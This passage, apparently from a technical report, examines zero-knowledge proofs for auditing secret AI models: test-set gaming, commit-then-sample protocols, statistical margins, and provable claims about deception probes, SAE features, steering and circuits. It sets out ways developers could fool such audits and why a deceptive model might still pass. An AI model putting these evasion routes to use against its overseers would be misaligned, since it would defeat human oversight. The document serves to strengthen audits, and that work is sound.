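Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took 47 to 328 seconds for their full-size classifier, depending on numerical precision. Training needs more precision than inference because many adjustments are so small that coarse rounding would reduce them to zero. On photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, the classifiers trained at high precision were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary training.

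They estimated what several audits would cost at the cloud prices of the time:

- To check whether the recommender was suppressing a film, they estimated the film's rank from a random sample. This cost $0.42 for a margin of 5 percentage points and $10.59 for a margin of 1 point.
- To check whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's work, they needed $108, or about 10 cents per image.
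- To find out how the recommender would have behaved after a change to its inputs or settings, they had to prove the training twice, for $8,456.

The ZkAudit paper compares the last figure with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. This comparison favors ZkAudit, because there is much less to audit in a film recommender than in an S&P 500 company.

Proving the training of a large language model is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an 11-layer image network. A language model has far more weights and trains for many steps.

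### An audit built around such proofs

A proof is of little use to a regulator until someone has decided what to prove and who checks it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose a workflow for this, ZKMLOps, in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, and have since revised it. In their example, a bank must show an auditing firm that its credit scores come from an approved model.

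The firm sends a request letter. A software architect and a machine-learning engineer at the bank then write a specification that records the purpose of the audit, the model, the proof system and the weaknesses they accept. In the example, they pick a proof system that a future quantum computer could break, reasoning that the proof only has to hold up for 5 to 10 years. The bank makes the proof and sends it to the firm with the verification key, the commitment to the model and a fingerprint of the approved inputs.

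Even if the proof checks out, the firm cannot issue a certificate until it has established where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches what the regulation requires, and whether the bank runs the model it committed to. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that proofs relocate trust rather than remove it. The auditor no longer has to trust the bank to be honest about the calculation, but does have to trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the bank's files.

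The commitment covers the model's equations, rounded weights and lookup tables, so any update or recalibration invalidates all earlier proofs. A developer that changes its model every few weeks would have to repeat the audit just as often.

Scaramuzza and colleagues ran the workflow on two tiny models for tabular data and on five image networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights. Each proof for an image network took about 8 seconds, and the software that managed the audit added roughly half a second. Managing the audit is therefore not an obstacle, although none of these models was a language model.

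The approved inputs in the example are a "golden" dataset that the regulator has validated. A fixed dataset is enough for the bank's narrow claim that certain scores came from a certain model, but it is much less suitable for predicting how the model will treat the next applicant.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

A proof about a fixed test set covers only that test set. Readers care about the deception probe's 1% in the running example because they expect a similar rate on customers' future prompts. In ordinary research, that expectation is often reasonable because the researchers did not tune the model to the test. A developer that wants to pass an audit has a strong incentive to tune its model this way, and when the weights are secret, nobody else can check them for signs of it.

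Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a developer can certify a model at over 99% accuracy even though it scores under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The cryptography works as designed in such a case, and the certificate is correct because the model does score over 99% on the test set.

A proof of training, like the one in ZkAudit, does not close this gap, because the developer chooses the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data as something ZkAudit cannot prevent, and South and colleagues concede something similar about verifiable evaluation. A developer could train a model to do well on the benchmark, serve that same model to customers, and pass every check.

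To see how common the problem is, Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. They found six at least partly vulnerable:

| Where the data come from | Schemes | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme doesn't specify when the developer first sees the test set, and its designers suggest public datasets | 3 | Yes, if the dataset is public |
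| The developer supplies the data | 3 | Yes |
| The data are real customer queries, or a test set that the developer sees only after committing to the model | 3 | No |

Among the schemes that held up, FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's query, so the developer has no test set to prepare for, but it gives no assurance before the model goes into use. OATH keeps checking fairness on customers' queries. In a 2022 scheme by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model, the client commits to a test set, and both put money into escrow. The client reveals the test set only after these steps. A developer who can't prove the promised accuracy loses the deposit.

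Even these three schemes certify results only for inputs that someone has examined. None includes a formal argument for extending those results to later inputs, but Luck and colleagues supply one.

### Commit first, then draw the test data

Standard soundness rules out a false score on the given test set but places no limit on how the model behaves elsewhere. Luck and colleagues propose a definition that refers to the whole distribution, meaning the source from which test items come. It uses three yes-or-no conditions. For accuracy, with $t$ as the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ as a margin, they are:

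- the goal: the model's true error rate over the distribution is at most $t$;
- the test: its measured error rate on the sample is at most $t+\delta$;
- the guarantee: its true error rate is at most $t+2\delta$.

The goal and the guarantee differ because a sample cannot reliably distinguish a model that is just good enough from one that is slightly too bad. The margin between them allows for samples that make an honest developer's model look worse than it is. A model that meets the goal should almost always pass. A developer that passes should almost always hold a model that meets the guarantee, a requirement that Luck and colleagues call relaxed knowledge soundness.

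With 10,000 test items, for example, the margin can be 2 percentage points. If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, the auditor passes every model with a measured rate of 7% or lower. The chance of failing a model with a true rate of 5%, or of passing one with a true rate above 9%, is then below one in a thousand in each case. Halving the margin to 1 point takes 40,000 items.

The protocol that achieves this has three steps:

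1. The developer commits to the model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws the test items at random from the distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on these items.

The first two steps must happen in this order because the test set has to be independent of both the model and its training data. The auditor draws the test set only after the developer commits, so the developer could not have prepared the model for those particular items during training.

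The developer might still try to wait for the test set and then pick weights that pass it from the many sets that share the model's fingerprint.

Luck and colleagues rule this out with a thought experiment in which they run the developer's side of the protocol on one random test set and extract the model it used. They then rewind to just after the commitment and run it again with a new random test set. If the developer uses the same model both times, the second test set is an independent test of that model, and a bad model will rarely pass. If it uses two different models, it has found two sets of weights with the same fingerprint, which a binding commitment makes infeasible.

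The chance that a cheating developer succeeds is then at most the soundness error of the proof system plus the chance that a random sample makes a bad model look better than it is. Proof systems can make the soundness error negligible. The sampling risk is usually much larger, so an auditor who wants more certainty should ask for more test items before stronger cryptography.

The protocol works with any suitable commitment and proof system. Luck and colleagues point out that it would repair the three schemes that are vulnerable only when the data is public. Verifiable evaluation could also adopt it, since South and colleagues' software makes proofs for any input and would only need to receive the test set later.

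Liang and colleagues' protocol for language models, zkLLMPoT, follows the same order of events. The auditor chooses what to measure and which values are acceptable, the developer fixes the equations and commits to the weights, and the auditor then sends the test texts. The developer proves how well the committed model predicts those texts, or its score on another measure the auditor chose, such as a gap between two groups or a penalty for failing to refuse harmful requests. Although its name refers to a proof of training, the protocol certifies only the outcome of training, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took.

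In their benchmarks, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, at a length of 512 tokens. These times cover the network's main operations, not a complete proof. The measures apply to texts that the auditor supplies, but the running example requires responses that the model writes itself.

### What 3,000 fresh prompts can establish

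Suppose the developer in the running example commits to its weights, the auditor then draws 3,000 fresh prompts, and the developer proves that the deception probe fired on 30 of the responses. The measured rate $\hat p$ is 1%. The true rate $p$ is the probability that the probe fires on the response to a new prompt from the same source. The developer benefits if $\hat p$ is lower than $p$, so the auditor needs to know how likely that is.

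Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, gives a limit. For $n$ prompts and any margin $\delta$,

$$\Pr[\,p-\hat p\ge\delta\,]\;\le\;e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

Luck and colleagues use a version with a factor of 2 in front, which covers errors in both directions. To find the margin for a given probability $\alpha$ of being misled, set the right side equal to $\alpha$ and solve:

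$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

For $\alpha$ of one in a million, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 13.8. Dividing by 6,000 and taking the square root gives 0.048. So there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than 4.8 percentage points. For $\alpha$ of one in a thousand, the margin is 3.4 points.

These probabilities describe the draw, so whatever model the developer committed to, at most one draw in a million will understate its rate by that much. They are not the probability that this particular model is bad, which would also depend on how much the auditor trusted the developer beforehand.

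At the stricter level, a measured rate of 1% therefore supports only the claim that the true rate is below 5.8%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. To reduce it to 1 point at the one-in-a-million level, the auditor would need about 69,000 prompts, and the developer would have to prove 23 times as many responses.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of samples needed here because it has to hold for every possible rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes for their film recommender, they aimed for margins of 5 points and 1 point, but the actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

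For rare events, the auditor can calculate the chance of a misleading sample more directly. If the true rate were 1.9%, one would expect 57 flagged responses out of 3,000, and the chance of seeing 30 or fewer is below one in a thousand. If it were 2.3%, one would expect 69, and the chance is below one in a million. The same proof therefore supports a much better claim:

| Accepted chance of being misled | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Highest plausible true rate, from Hoeffding | Highest plausible true rate, calculated directly |
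|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.4 points | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| One in a million | 4.8 points | 5.8% | 2.3% |

The evidence is weaker for the developer's other announcement, that suppressing the test direction raises the rate of harmful actions by less than 2 percentage points. For each prompt, the developer compares two runs, and the result is 1 if suppression turns a harmless response into a harmful one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. This range is twice as wide as before, which doubles the margin from Hoeffding's inequality to 6.8 points at one in a thousand and 9.6 points at one in a million.

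A measured rise of just under 2 points would then be compatible with a true rise of almost 9 points, even at the laxer level. The auditor would need about 138,000 prompts to reduce the margin to 1 point, and the developer would have to prove two runs for each prompt. If suppression changes few responses in either direction, a sharper calculation would help here too, but the developer would also have to prove how many responses changed.

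All of this assumes the prompts are independent draws. An auditor short of time may write 30 scenarios and produce 100 variants of each. That makes 3,000 prompts, but if the model treats all variants of a scenario alike, the effective sample size is 30. The margin at one in a thousand then grows from 3.4 to 34 percentage points.

### Who draws the prompts, and how often

The developer can't draw the prompts itself, even after it has committed, because it could generate many sets in private and submit the one with the best result. The auditor or another party that doesn't answer to the developer has to draw them.

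The same goes for anything else that could bias the result. If the model's output is partly random, the auditor should also supply the random seeds. The commitment needs to include the probe's direction, layer and threshold. Otherwise the developer could look at the 3,000 prompts and then choose a probe that rarely fires on them.

A developer could also commit to a slightly altered model after every failed audit and try again, giving a bad model another chance to pass by chance. If a bad model has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing each audit, its chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts could be nearly 10%. With a limit of one in a million per audit, that chance is at most about one in ten thousand. This is a good reason to insist on the stricter limit and to publish failed audits along with successful ones.

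Readers who took no part in the audit still have to trust whoever drew the prompts, because the proof would look the same if the auditor had shown the prompts to the developer beforehand. This requires less trust than a conventional audit, since the auditor never sees the weights and needs no privileged access. Several organisations could each contribute a share of the prompts, and then the share from a single honest organisation would support its own guarantee if it were large enough.

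Where the prompts come from matters as much as how they are drawn. Public randomness could select 3,000 prompts from a published pool of a million without anyone having to trust an auditor to keep a secret. But the developer could train on the whole pool, and the guarantee would cover only prompts in that pool. Likewise, if the auditor's prompts differ from what customers write, the calculation doesn't show how the model performs for customers.

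A test set loses its value for later models once the developer has seen it. The result for the original model remains valid because that model was already fixed. But the developer can take the 3,000 prompts into account when training the next version. The prompts are then no longer independent of the weights, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, however carefully the auditor drew them. Replacing only some of the prompts does not help much. In Luck and colleagues' experiments, a developer who knew a small fraction of the audit data could mislead the audit.

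Luck and colleagues see three ways to deal with this. The auditor can collect fresh data for every audit, which is expensive if the items need expert labels. The two sides can use multi-party computation to hide the test items from the developer even during the audit, but this makes an already slow calculation slower. Or the audit can run continuously on the queries that customers send, but then customers have to take part, and problems are found only after the model is in use.

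## Writing interpretability claims as statements that can be proved

Fresh prompts protect a test only if the developer and the auditor have already agreed on what to measure. Liang and colleagues write any such measurement as $v=\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S))$, where $f_\theta$ is the committed model, $S$ is the auditor's texts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a formula the auditor chose to turn the model's outputs into a number $v$. One of their examples is a safety score computed from the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. An interpretability claim has the same form if $\mathcal{L}$ can also use the activations, which the prover has to commit to anyway.

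Changing the formula has little effect on proving time. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, the step that produces the logits took at most 1.5% of the proving time, and further calculations add little if they reuse the same run. A claim that needs a second run of the model also needs a proof of that run, so proving time depends mainly on the number of runs.

### A probe's firing rate

Auditors regularly use probes to look for deception and hidden goals. The premise, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), is that safety-relevant structure may be easier to read from a model's activations than to draw out through its behaviour.

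In the running example, the developer announces that a deception probe fires on 1% of responses. The public part of the full statement consists of the fingerprints $c_W$ and $c_v$ of the weights and the probe's direction, the 3,000 prompts $x_i$ with their random seeds $r_i$, the layer, the threshold $\tau$ and the count of 30. The developer proves that it knows weights $W$, a direction $v$ and random numbers $\rho_W$ and $\rho_v$ such that:

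1. $\mathrm{Commit}(W;\rho_W)=c_W$ and $\mathrm{Commit}(v;\rho_v)=c_v$.
2. For every $i$, the model with weights $W$ writes the response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ with seed $r_i$.
3. On the $T_i$ tokens of that response, the model's activations at the chosen layer are $a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,T_i}$.
4. $\#\{\,i : v\cdot\sum_t a_{i,t} > \tau\,T_i\,\}=30$.

The last line compares the average activation with the threshold, with both sides multiplied by $T_i$ to avoid division. For each response, the prover supplies a secret bit, which is 1 if the probe fires. The prover uses a range check to show that each bit matches the comparison, then proves that the 3,000 bits add up to 30.

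Applying the probe takes a few thousand multiplications per response. Nearly all the work is in proving that the model wrote the responses and produced these activations, which takes one model run per prompt. If the claim were about texts written by someone else, the second line would be unnecessary, and the proof could stop at the probe's layer.

If the direction is secret, the statement also has to rule out a useless probe. The auditor could supply 500 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts, and the developer could prove how many of each the probe flags. If it flags 100 of the deceptive ones and none of the honest ones, it catches a fifth of deceptive responses. Then 30 flagged responses would suggest about 150 deceptive ones, or 5% of all responses instead of 1%.

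*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) describes the closest thing to a proved probe, a system that checks whether a language model's answer is supported by the documents the model was given. The system averages the activations over the most informative words of the answer, measures how far the result lies from a representation of the documents, and flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold. On medical questions with Llama 3 8B, it ranked a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one about 94% of the time.

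The zero-knowledge proof in LatentAudit covers only the distance and the threshold. The operator supplies the activations, and the proof does not show that they came from a run of the model, so a dishonest operator could enter the activations of a better answer. The reported proving time of 11.9 milliseconds is also hard to believe. For Llama 3 8B, the distance formula uses a matrix of about 17 million numbers, and South and colleagues, using the same software, needed 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 weights.

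LatentAudit is more useful as evidence about rounding. With activations rounded to 16 fractional bits, the test kept 99.8% of its original accuracy, but with 8 bits it kept only 82%. Yu and colleagues also tighten the threshold by a safety margin so that rounding cannot let a risky answer through, and a developer could do the same with a deception probe. However, LatentAudit rounded only the test, not the model that produced the activations.

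A proof about a probe must also be linked to a proof of the model's run. The probe's proof could do this by opening one of the commitments that *NanoZK* places between layers, which would force it to use the activations the model actually computed.

### Reconstruction error and feature rates

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, gives the usual formulas for the feature strengths $z$ of an activation vector $a$ and for the vector $\hat a$ that an SAE rebuilds from them:

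$$z=\mathrm{Encoder}(a),\qquad \hat a=b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $b$ is a constant vector. A developer who says that its SAE captures most of what happens at a layer can prove

$$\sum_{i,t}\lVert a_{i,t}-\hat a_{i,t}\rVert^2\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i,t}\lVert a_{i,t}-\bar a\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the SAE misses at most 10% of the variation.

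This condition alone is too easy to meet. A dictionary with two features for each number in the activation vector, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, rebuilds every vector perfectly but explains nothing. About half of its features are active at any time, whereas *SAEMark* (2025), which uses SAEs to watermark text, puts the share for real SAEs at 5% or less. The statement therefore also needs an upper limit on the average number of active features.

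The claim that feature $f$ fires on at most $n$ responses has the form

$$\#\{\,i:\max_t z_{i,t,f}>\theta\,\}\le n.$$

In many SAEs, each feature has its own threshold and does not depend on the other features. The prover then needs only the part of the encoder that belongs to feature $f$, and proving the claim takes as little computation as proving one about a probe. To prove a claim about reconstruction error, the prover needs the whole dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with eight times as many features as there are numbers in the activation vector. Each such SAE has 32,768 features and about 268 million weights, or 3% of the size of the model. For both kinds of claim, the model runs once per text.

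### Steering and ablation

For a direction $u$ of any length and a strength $s$, the ablation formula becomes

$$a\;\mapsto\;a-s\,\frac{u\cdot a}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

With $u=(3,4)$, $a=(10,5)$ and $s=1$, $u\cdot a$ is 50 and $u\cdot u$ is 25. The developer subtracts $2u=(6,8)$, which leaves $(4,-3)$, and $u\cdot(4,-3)=0$. The prover can supply the factor 2 as part of its record, so the proof only has to check multiplications. The edit at each token depends only on that token's activations, so the prover can still process a finished response in a single pass. The statement must specify whether the edit applies to the prompt, the response or both.

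For the developer's second announcement, the public part consists of the fingerprints $c_W$ and $c_u$, the prompts and seeds, the layer, the strength $s$, a grader $G$ that returns 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and the limit of 60. The developer proves that it knows $W$, $u$ and the random numbers in the commitments such that:

1. $\mathrm{Commit}(W;\rho_W)=c_W$ and $\mathrm{Commit}(u;\rho_u)=c_u$.
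2. For every $i$, the unmodified model writes $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ with seed $r_i$.
3. For every $i$, the model with $u$ suppressed writes $y'_i$ to the same prompt with the same seed.
4. $\sum_i \big(G(x_i,y'_i)-G(x_i,y_i)\big)<60$.

This takes two runs per prompt, or 6,000 in all. Until the two responses first differ, the layers below the edit compute the same numbers in both runs, so the prover could reuse that part, but nothing after that point. If the developer also suppressed five irrelevant directions as controls, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, it would have to prove seven runs per prompt, or 21,000 in all.

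The developer should also publish the number of harmful actions in the unmodified runs. A rise from 10 to 60 and a rise from 1,500 to 1,550 both satisfy the fourth condition, but the two models would be very different.

The easiest way to fake this result is to skip the suppression, since the claim is that suppression makes little difference, and transcripts alone would not expose this. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) shows on a small scale that different internal states can produce the same answer. Belay trained models on an arithmetic task in which every answer has to pass through two internal states. In one case, replacing the first state, 4, with 12 changed the second from 5 to 13, but the final answer was still 5. To show which state a run had used, Belay had trusted software record it and sign the record with a secret key. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need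 to trust that software, but his models are small, with at most 546,088 weights.

The fourth condition also requires judging what counts as harmful. If the developer publishes both responses to every prompt, readers can judge that themselves, and the proof only has to cover the model's runs. But that means releasing 6,000 transcripts, which competitors could train on and might contain dangerous instructions. If the responses stay secret, the grader is usually another AI model, and the developer has to prove the grader's runs too.

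*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving the runs of reward models, which score a language model's responses. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, a proved score took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. At that speed, the prototype would take three and a half days to two weeks to produce 6,000 scores. The integer versions of the reward models agreed with the originals on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two responses, which could be too imprecise for a claim about a difference of 2 percentage points.

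The proof must also show that the score belongs to the right response. Liao and colleagues tried six kinds of substitution in the details around an ordinary proof of inference, such as changing which request the score was for, and the proof remained valid every time. Their own system rejects these substitutions, but its proof doesn't cover the step that turns the text into a list of numbers. In the running example, the proofs of the model's run and the grader's run would both have to use the same committed response. Otherwise the developer could have the grader score a harmless text in place of a harmful one.

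### How much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, together with their connections, that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". They measured the behaviour as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

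To test a circuit, they fixed every component outside it at its average value over a dataset and checked how much of the behaviour was left. Write $m(M)$ for the average logit difference in the full model, $m(C)$ for the circuit alone, $m(\bar C)$ for the model without the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with all components fixed. The two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

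If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone 3.8, the model without the circuit 0.2 and the fully fixed model 0, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Despite its name, a completeness score near zero is good, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. Provided that $m(M)$ is greater than $m(\varnothing)$, a claim of at least 90% faithfulness becomes

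$$m(C)-m(\varnothing)\;\ge\;0.9\,\big(m(M)-m(\varnothing)\big).$$

Computing both scores takes four runs per text, plus the runs that determine the averages. Each run is short because it covers a single unfinished sentence and the model does not have to write anything. Arora and colleagues evaluated each task on 40 held-out pairs of sentences. Scoring one sentence from each pair would take 160 runs, far fewer than the 6,000 in the steering example. However, behaviours that matter for safety rarely come down to a choice between two words.

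The proof doesn't need to cover the search for the circuit, because any circuit that passes the test supports the claim. Arora and colleagues compared two search methods, one of which needed ten times as many backward passes through the network as the other, but the verifier doesn't need to know which one the developer used. With the better method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. The developer could commit to its list of neurons and publish only the list's length.

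### A model before and after training

Developers often want to show that a round of training improved something. If $R(W)$ is any of the rates above, the claim is

$$R(W_1)-R(W_0)\le-\delta,$$

where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the committed weights before and after. Liang and colleagues' protocol allows for such a reference model. The number of runs doubles, because each model has to process every text.

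The two fingerprints don't show that one model came from the other. A developer could commit to a deliberately bad model as $W_0$ and take credit for the improvement. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' proof of training would rule this out but is impractical for large language models. A more practical safeguard is for developers to publish every model's fingerprint at release. This prevents a developer from inventing a predecessor afterwards, though it doesn't prove that the later model came from the earlier one.

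The comparison may also measure different things in the two models. Training can change which direction corresponds to deception, so an old probe may fire less often on a model that is just as deceptive. The developer should therefore prove the probe's results on labelled transcripts, or the SAE's reconstruction error, for both models. The results also depend on the choice of texts. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training reduced prediction loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

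For all these claims, the weights are secret and their fingerprint is public. The rest varies:

| Claim | Also public | Also secret | Runs | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's firing rate | Prompts, seeds, layer, threshold, fingerprint of the direction | Direction, responses, activations | 1 per prompt | One count |
| SAE's reconstruction error | Texts, layer, fingerprint of the dictionary, limits on error and active features | Dictionary, activations | 1 per text | How well the dictionary fits |
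| SAE feature's firing rate | Texts, layer, fingerprint of the dictionary, number of the feature | Dictionary, activations | 1 per text | One count |
| Effect of steering or ablation | Prompts, seeds, layer, strength, grader | Direction, both responses unless published | 2 per prompt, 1 more per control, and the grader's runs | Rate of harmful actions and its change |
| Circuit's share of a behaviour | Texts, competing answers, size of the circuit | List of components, average activations | 4 per text, plus those for the averages | Two scores |
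| Before and after training | Both fingerprints, texts | Both sets of weights | Twice as many as for one model | Effect of the training on the rate |

### What published results give away

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret data but reveals the result. A count between 0 and 3,000 contains less than 12 bits of information, so one published firing rate reveals very little about a model. A list of which responses the probe flagged contains up to 3,000 bits. If audits overlap, counts can also reveal the probe's result for a single response, because subtracting the count for 2,999 prompts from the count for the same prompts plus one more gives the result for the added prompt.

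Exact readings are more dangerous because each reading $v\cdot a$ is a linear equation in the unknown numbers in $a$. An auditor who could choose the directions could recover all 4,096 numbers in the vector from readings along 4,096 linearly independent directions on the same token. With enough vectors from before and after a layer, the auditor could start to reconstruct that layer's weights.

Attackers already use this kind of reasoning on simpler models. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies how explanations help attackers copy models, describes earlier work that recovered linear models from their predictions by solving equations. Some explanations make this easier. One popular explanation is the gradient, which shows how strongly each input affects the output, and a linear model's gradient is simply its weights.

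Explanations can also expose training data. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) cites a finding that attackers can tell more reliably whether a record was in the training data if they see explanations along with the predictions. These attacks use explanations of individual predictions, so they indicate only roughly what a published SAE would reveal.

A published dictionary would reveal at least how many numbers the layer's activation vector has and how the feature directions relate to each other. Publishing only a commitment to the dictionary avoids this, but then outsiders can't examine the features for themselves. Developers can limit leakage by publishing counts instead of readings, fixing the directions in advance and restricting the number of audits.

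### ExpProof: proved explanations of small secret models

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents the nearest system that has been built and tested. In its example, a bank rejects a loan application and has to explain the decision. The bank keeps its model secret and has a motive to give a harmless-looking explanation, which it could produce by using a different model for the explanation or choosing settings that hide discrimination.

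ExpProof uses an explanation method called LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear formula. For a loan applicant, LIME generates 300 slightly different applicants and records the model's decision on each. It then fits the formula to these decisions, optionally giving more weight to the applicants most like the real one. Finally, it reports the five features with the largest coefficients, which might include income or age.

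The bank commits to its model in advance and proves each step:

1. **Drawing the invented applicants.** The bank commits to a random number at the start, and the customer sends another one with the application. A hash of their sum determines the invented applicants, so neither side can choose them.
2. **Running the model.** The bank proves the model's decision on the real applicant and on all 300 invented ones.
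3. **Weighting them.** A lookup table supplies the exponential function in the weights.
4. **Fitting the formula.** The bank proves that its formula is close to the best possible one without proving how it found it.

The last step uses a property of the fitting problem called duality. Every linear formula has a score, where lower is better, that combines its errors with a penalty for large coefficients. A second, related problem provides numbers that no formula's score can fall below. If the bank's formula scores 10.0 and the bank can show that no formula scores below 9.9, its score is within 0.1 of the best possible. The verifier can therefore confirm a claim about infinitely many formulas by checking only two numbers.

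Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard datasets about income and credit. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the other models were random forests of five or six decision trees. They also tried BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes. It helps when all the invented applicants would otherwise get the same decision, which leaves nothing to explain. For the version of LIME that they recommend, the costs were:

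| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

The same method would be slow for a language model, because every explanation needs hundreds of runs. At the speed of Liang and colleagues' system, 300 runs of a model with a little over a billion weights would take three to five hours.

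A bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking LIME explanations, and the ExpProof proof would still be valid because the explanations would be the correct output of LIME. Yadav and colleagues suggest proofs of training as a remedy. They also say that explanations need to be faithful and stable, which their system doesn't guarantee. An ExpProof proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the predictions and explanations already reveal.

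LIME also uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so ExpProof proves nothing about activations. In 2024, South and colleagues came closer to proving an intervention. They fed chosen internal values into the second half of a small image generator and proved which pictures came out. An inspector could use a grid of such values to look for undesirable pictures.

Searches in December 2026 found no system that proves an SAE, steering or circuit result on a secret language model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) instead uses commitments to SAE features to detect a swapped model, and *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes interpretability tools that run inside secure enclaves. The building blocks for a proof exist, since proofs of language-model runs already cover the activations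 and the remaining formulas are mostly simple arithmetic. But until someone combines them, the statements above are designs whose computing requirements have not been measured.

### "We searched and found no deceptive feature"

This is a claim that many readers would most like to see proved. It has no predicate as it stands, because "searched" could mean anything. The developer can name the search, though. Let $F$ be the features in a committed dictionary that the developer has labelled as related to deception. The claim that none of them fired on the test texts is

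$$\max_{f\in F}\,\max_{i,t}\,z_{i,t,f}\le\theta.$$

The proof would not show that the labels are right. A more thorough search would ignore the labels and test how well each of the 32,768 features separates the auditor's deceptive transcripts from the honest ones. For 1,000 transcripts, that means about 33 million comparisons, which take far less computation than running the model. The developer could then prove that no feature in this dictionary separates the two groups with more than, say, 60% accuracy.

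The duality argument from ExpProof could take this further, because common ways of training a linear probe also solve an optimization problem with a provable lower bound. A developer could use that bound to show that no linear probe at the chosen layer fits the auditor's labels better than a stated limit. The auditor would need many more transcripts than the activation vector has numbers, because with fewer, some linear probe can separate almost any two groups.

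Each of these statements covers only a particular layer, set of texts and kind of detector, so a deceptive model could still pass. SAEs don't rebuild activations perfectly, as Arora and colleagues note, and the missing part may matter. If an SAE rebuilds $(10,1)$ as $(10,0)$, it loses only about 1% of the squared length but all of the second number. SAEs can also split one concept across several features, or a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a general feature for lying might not activate on lies about money because a more specific feature activates instead.

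Belay trained three more transformers on the arithmetic task without specifying which internal states they should use, and all three learned it perfectly. He searched one of them for a usable intermediate state with linear probes and found none. The model must have computed the answer in a form that these probes could not detect.

### "This feature represents deception"

Parts of this claim are easy to write as predicates. The developer can prove that the feature fires on at least 90% of the auditor's deceptive transcripts and at most 1% of the honest ones, and that strengthening the feature makes the model deceive more often.

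These results could also arise if the feature tracks fiction, role-play or talk of secrets, and these are more common in the deceptive transcripts. Better transcripts can rule out particular alternatives, and each such test can have its own proof. But saying that the feature "represents deception" means that no alternative fits better, including those nobody has thought of, and nobody can list those to test them.

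The steering result doesn't settle this either. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that different interventions can have the same effect on behaviour, so an intervention that works need not identify a unique internal representation. It asks whether a steering vector that works recreates an activation the model naturally uses. A steering vector might make a model lie by pushing it into a state it never reaches on its own.

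### "No other circuit matters"

For a given model and set of texts, there are finitely many circuits, so in principle this claim has a predicate. But Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons of the kind that Arora and colleagues used, and they form about $10^{757}$ sets of 200, too many to test. LIME has even more possible linear formulas, but a short calculation gives a bound that covers all of them. No comparable shortcut is known for circuits.

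A low completeness score is the nearest provable substitute. It shows that when the developer disables the named circuit, the rest of the model doesn't produce the behaviour on the listed texts. Other circuits that overlap with the named one could still explain the behaviour equally well. Arora and colleagues found circuits made of neurons that were as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features, so passing the test doesn't show that a circuit is the only good description of what the model does.

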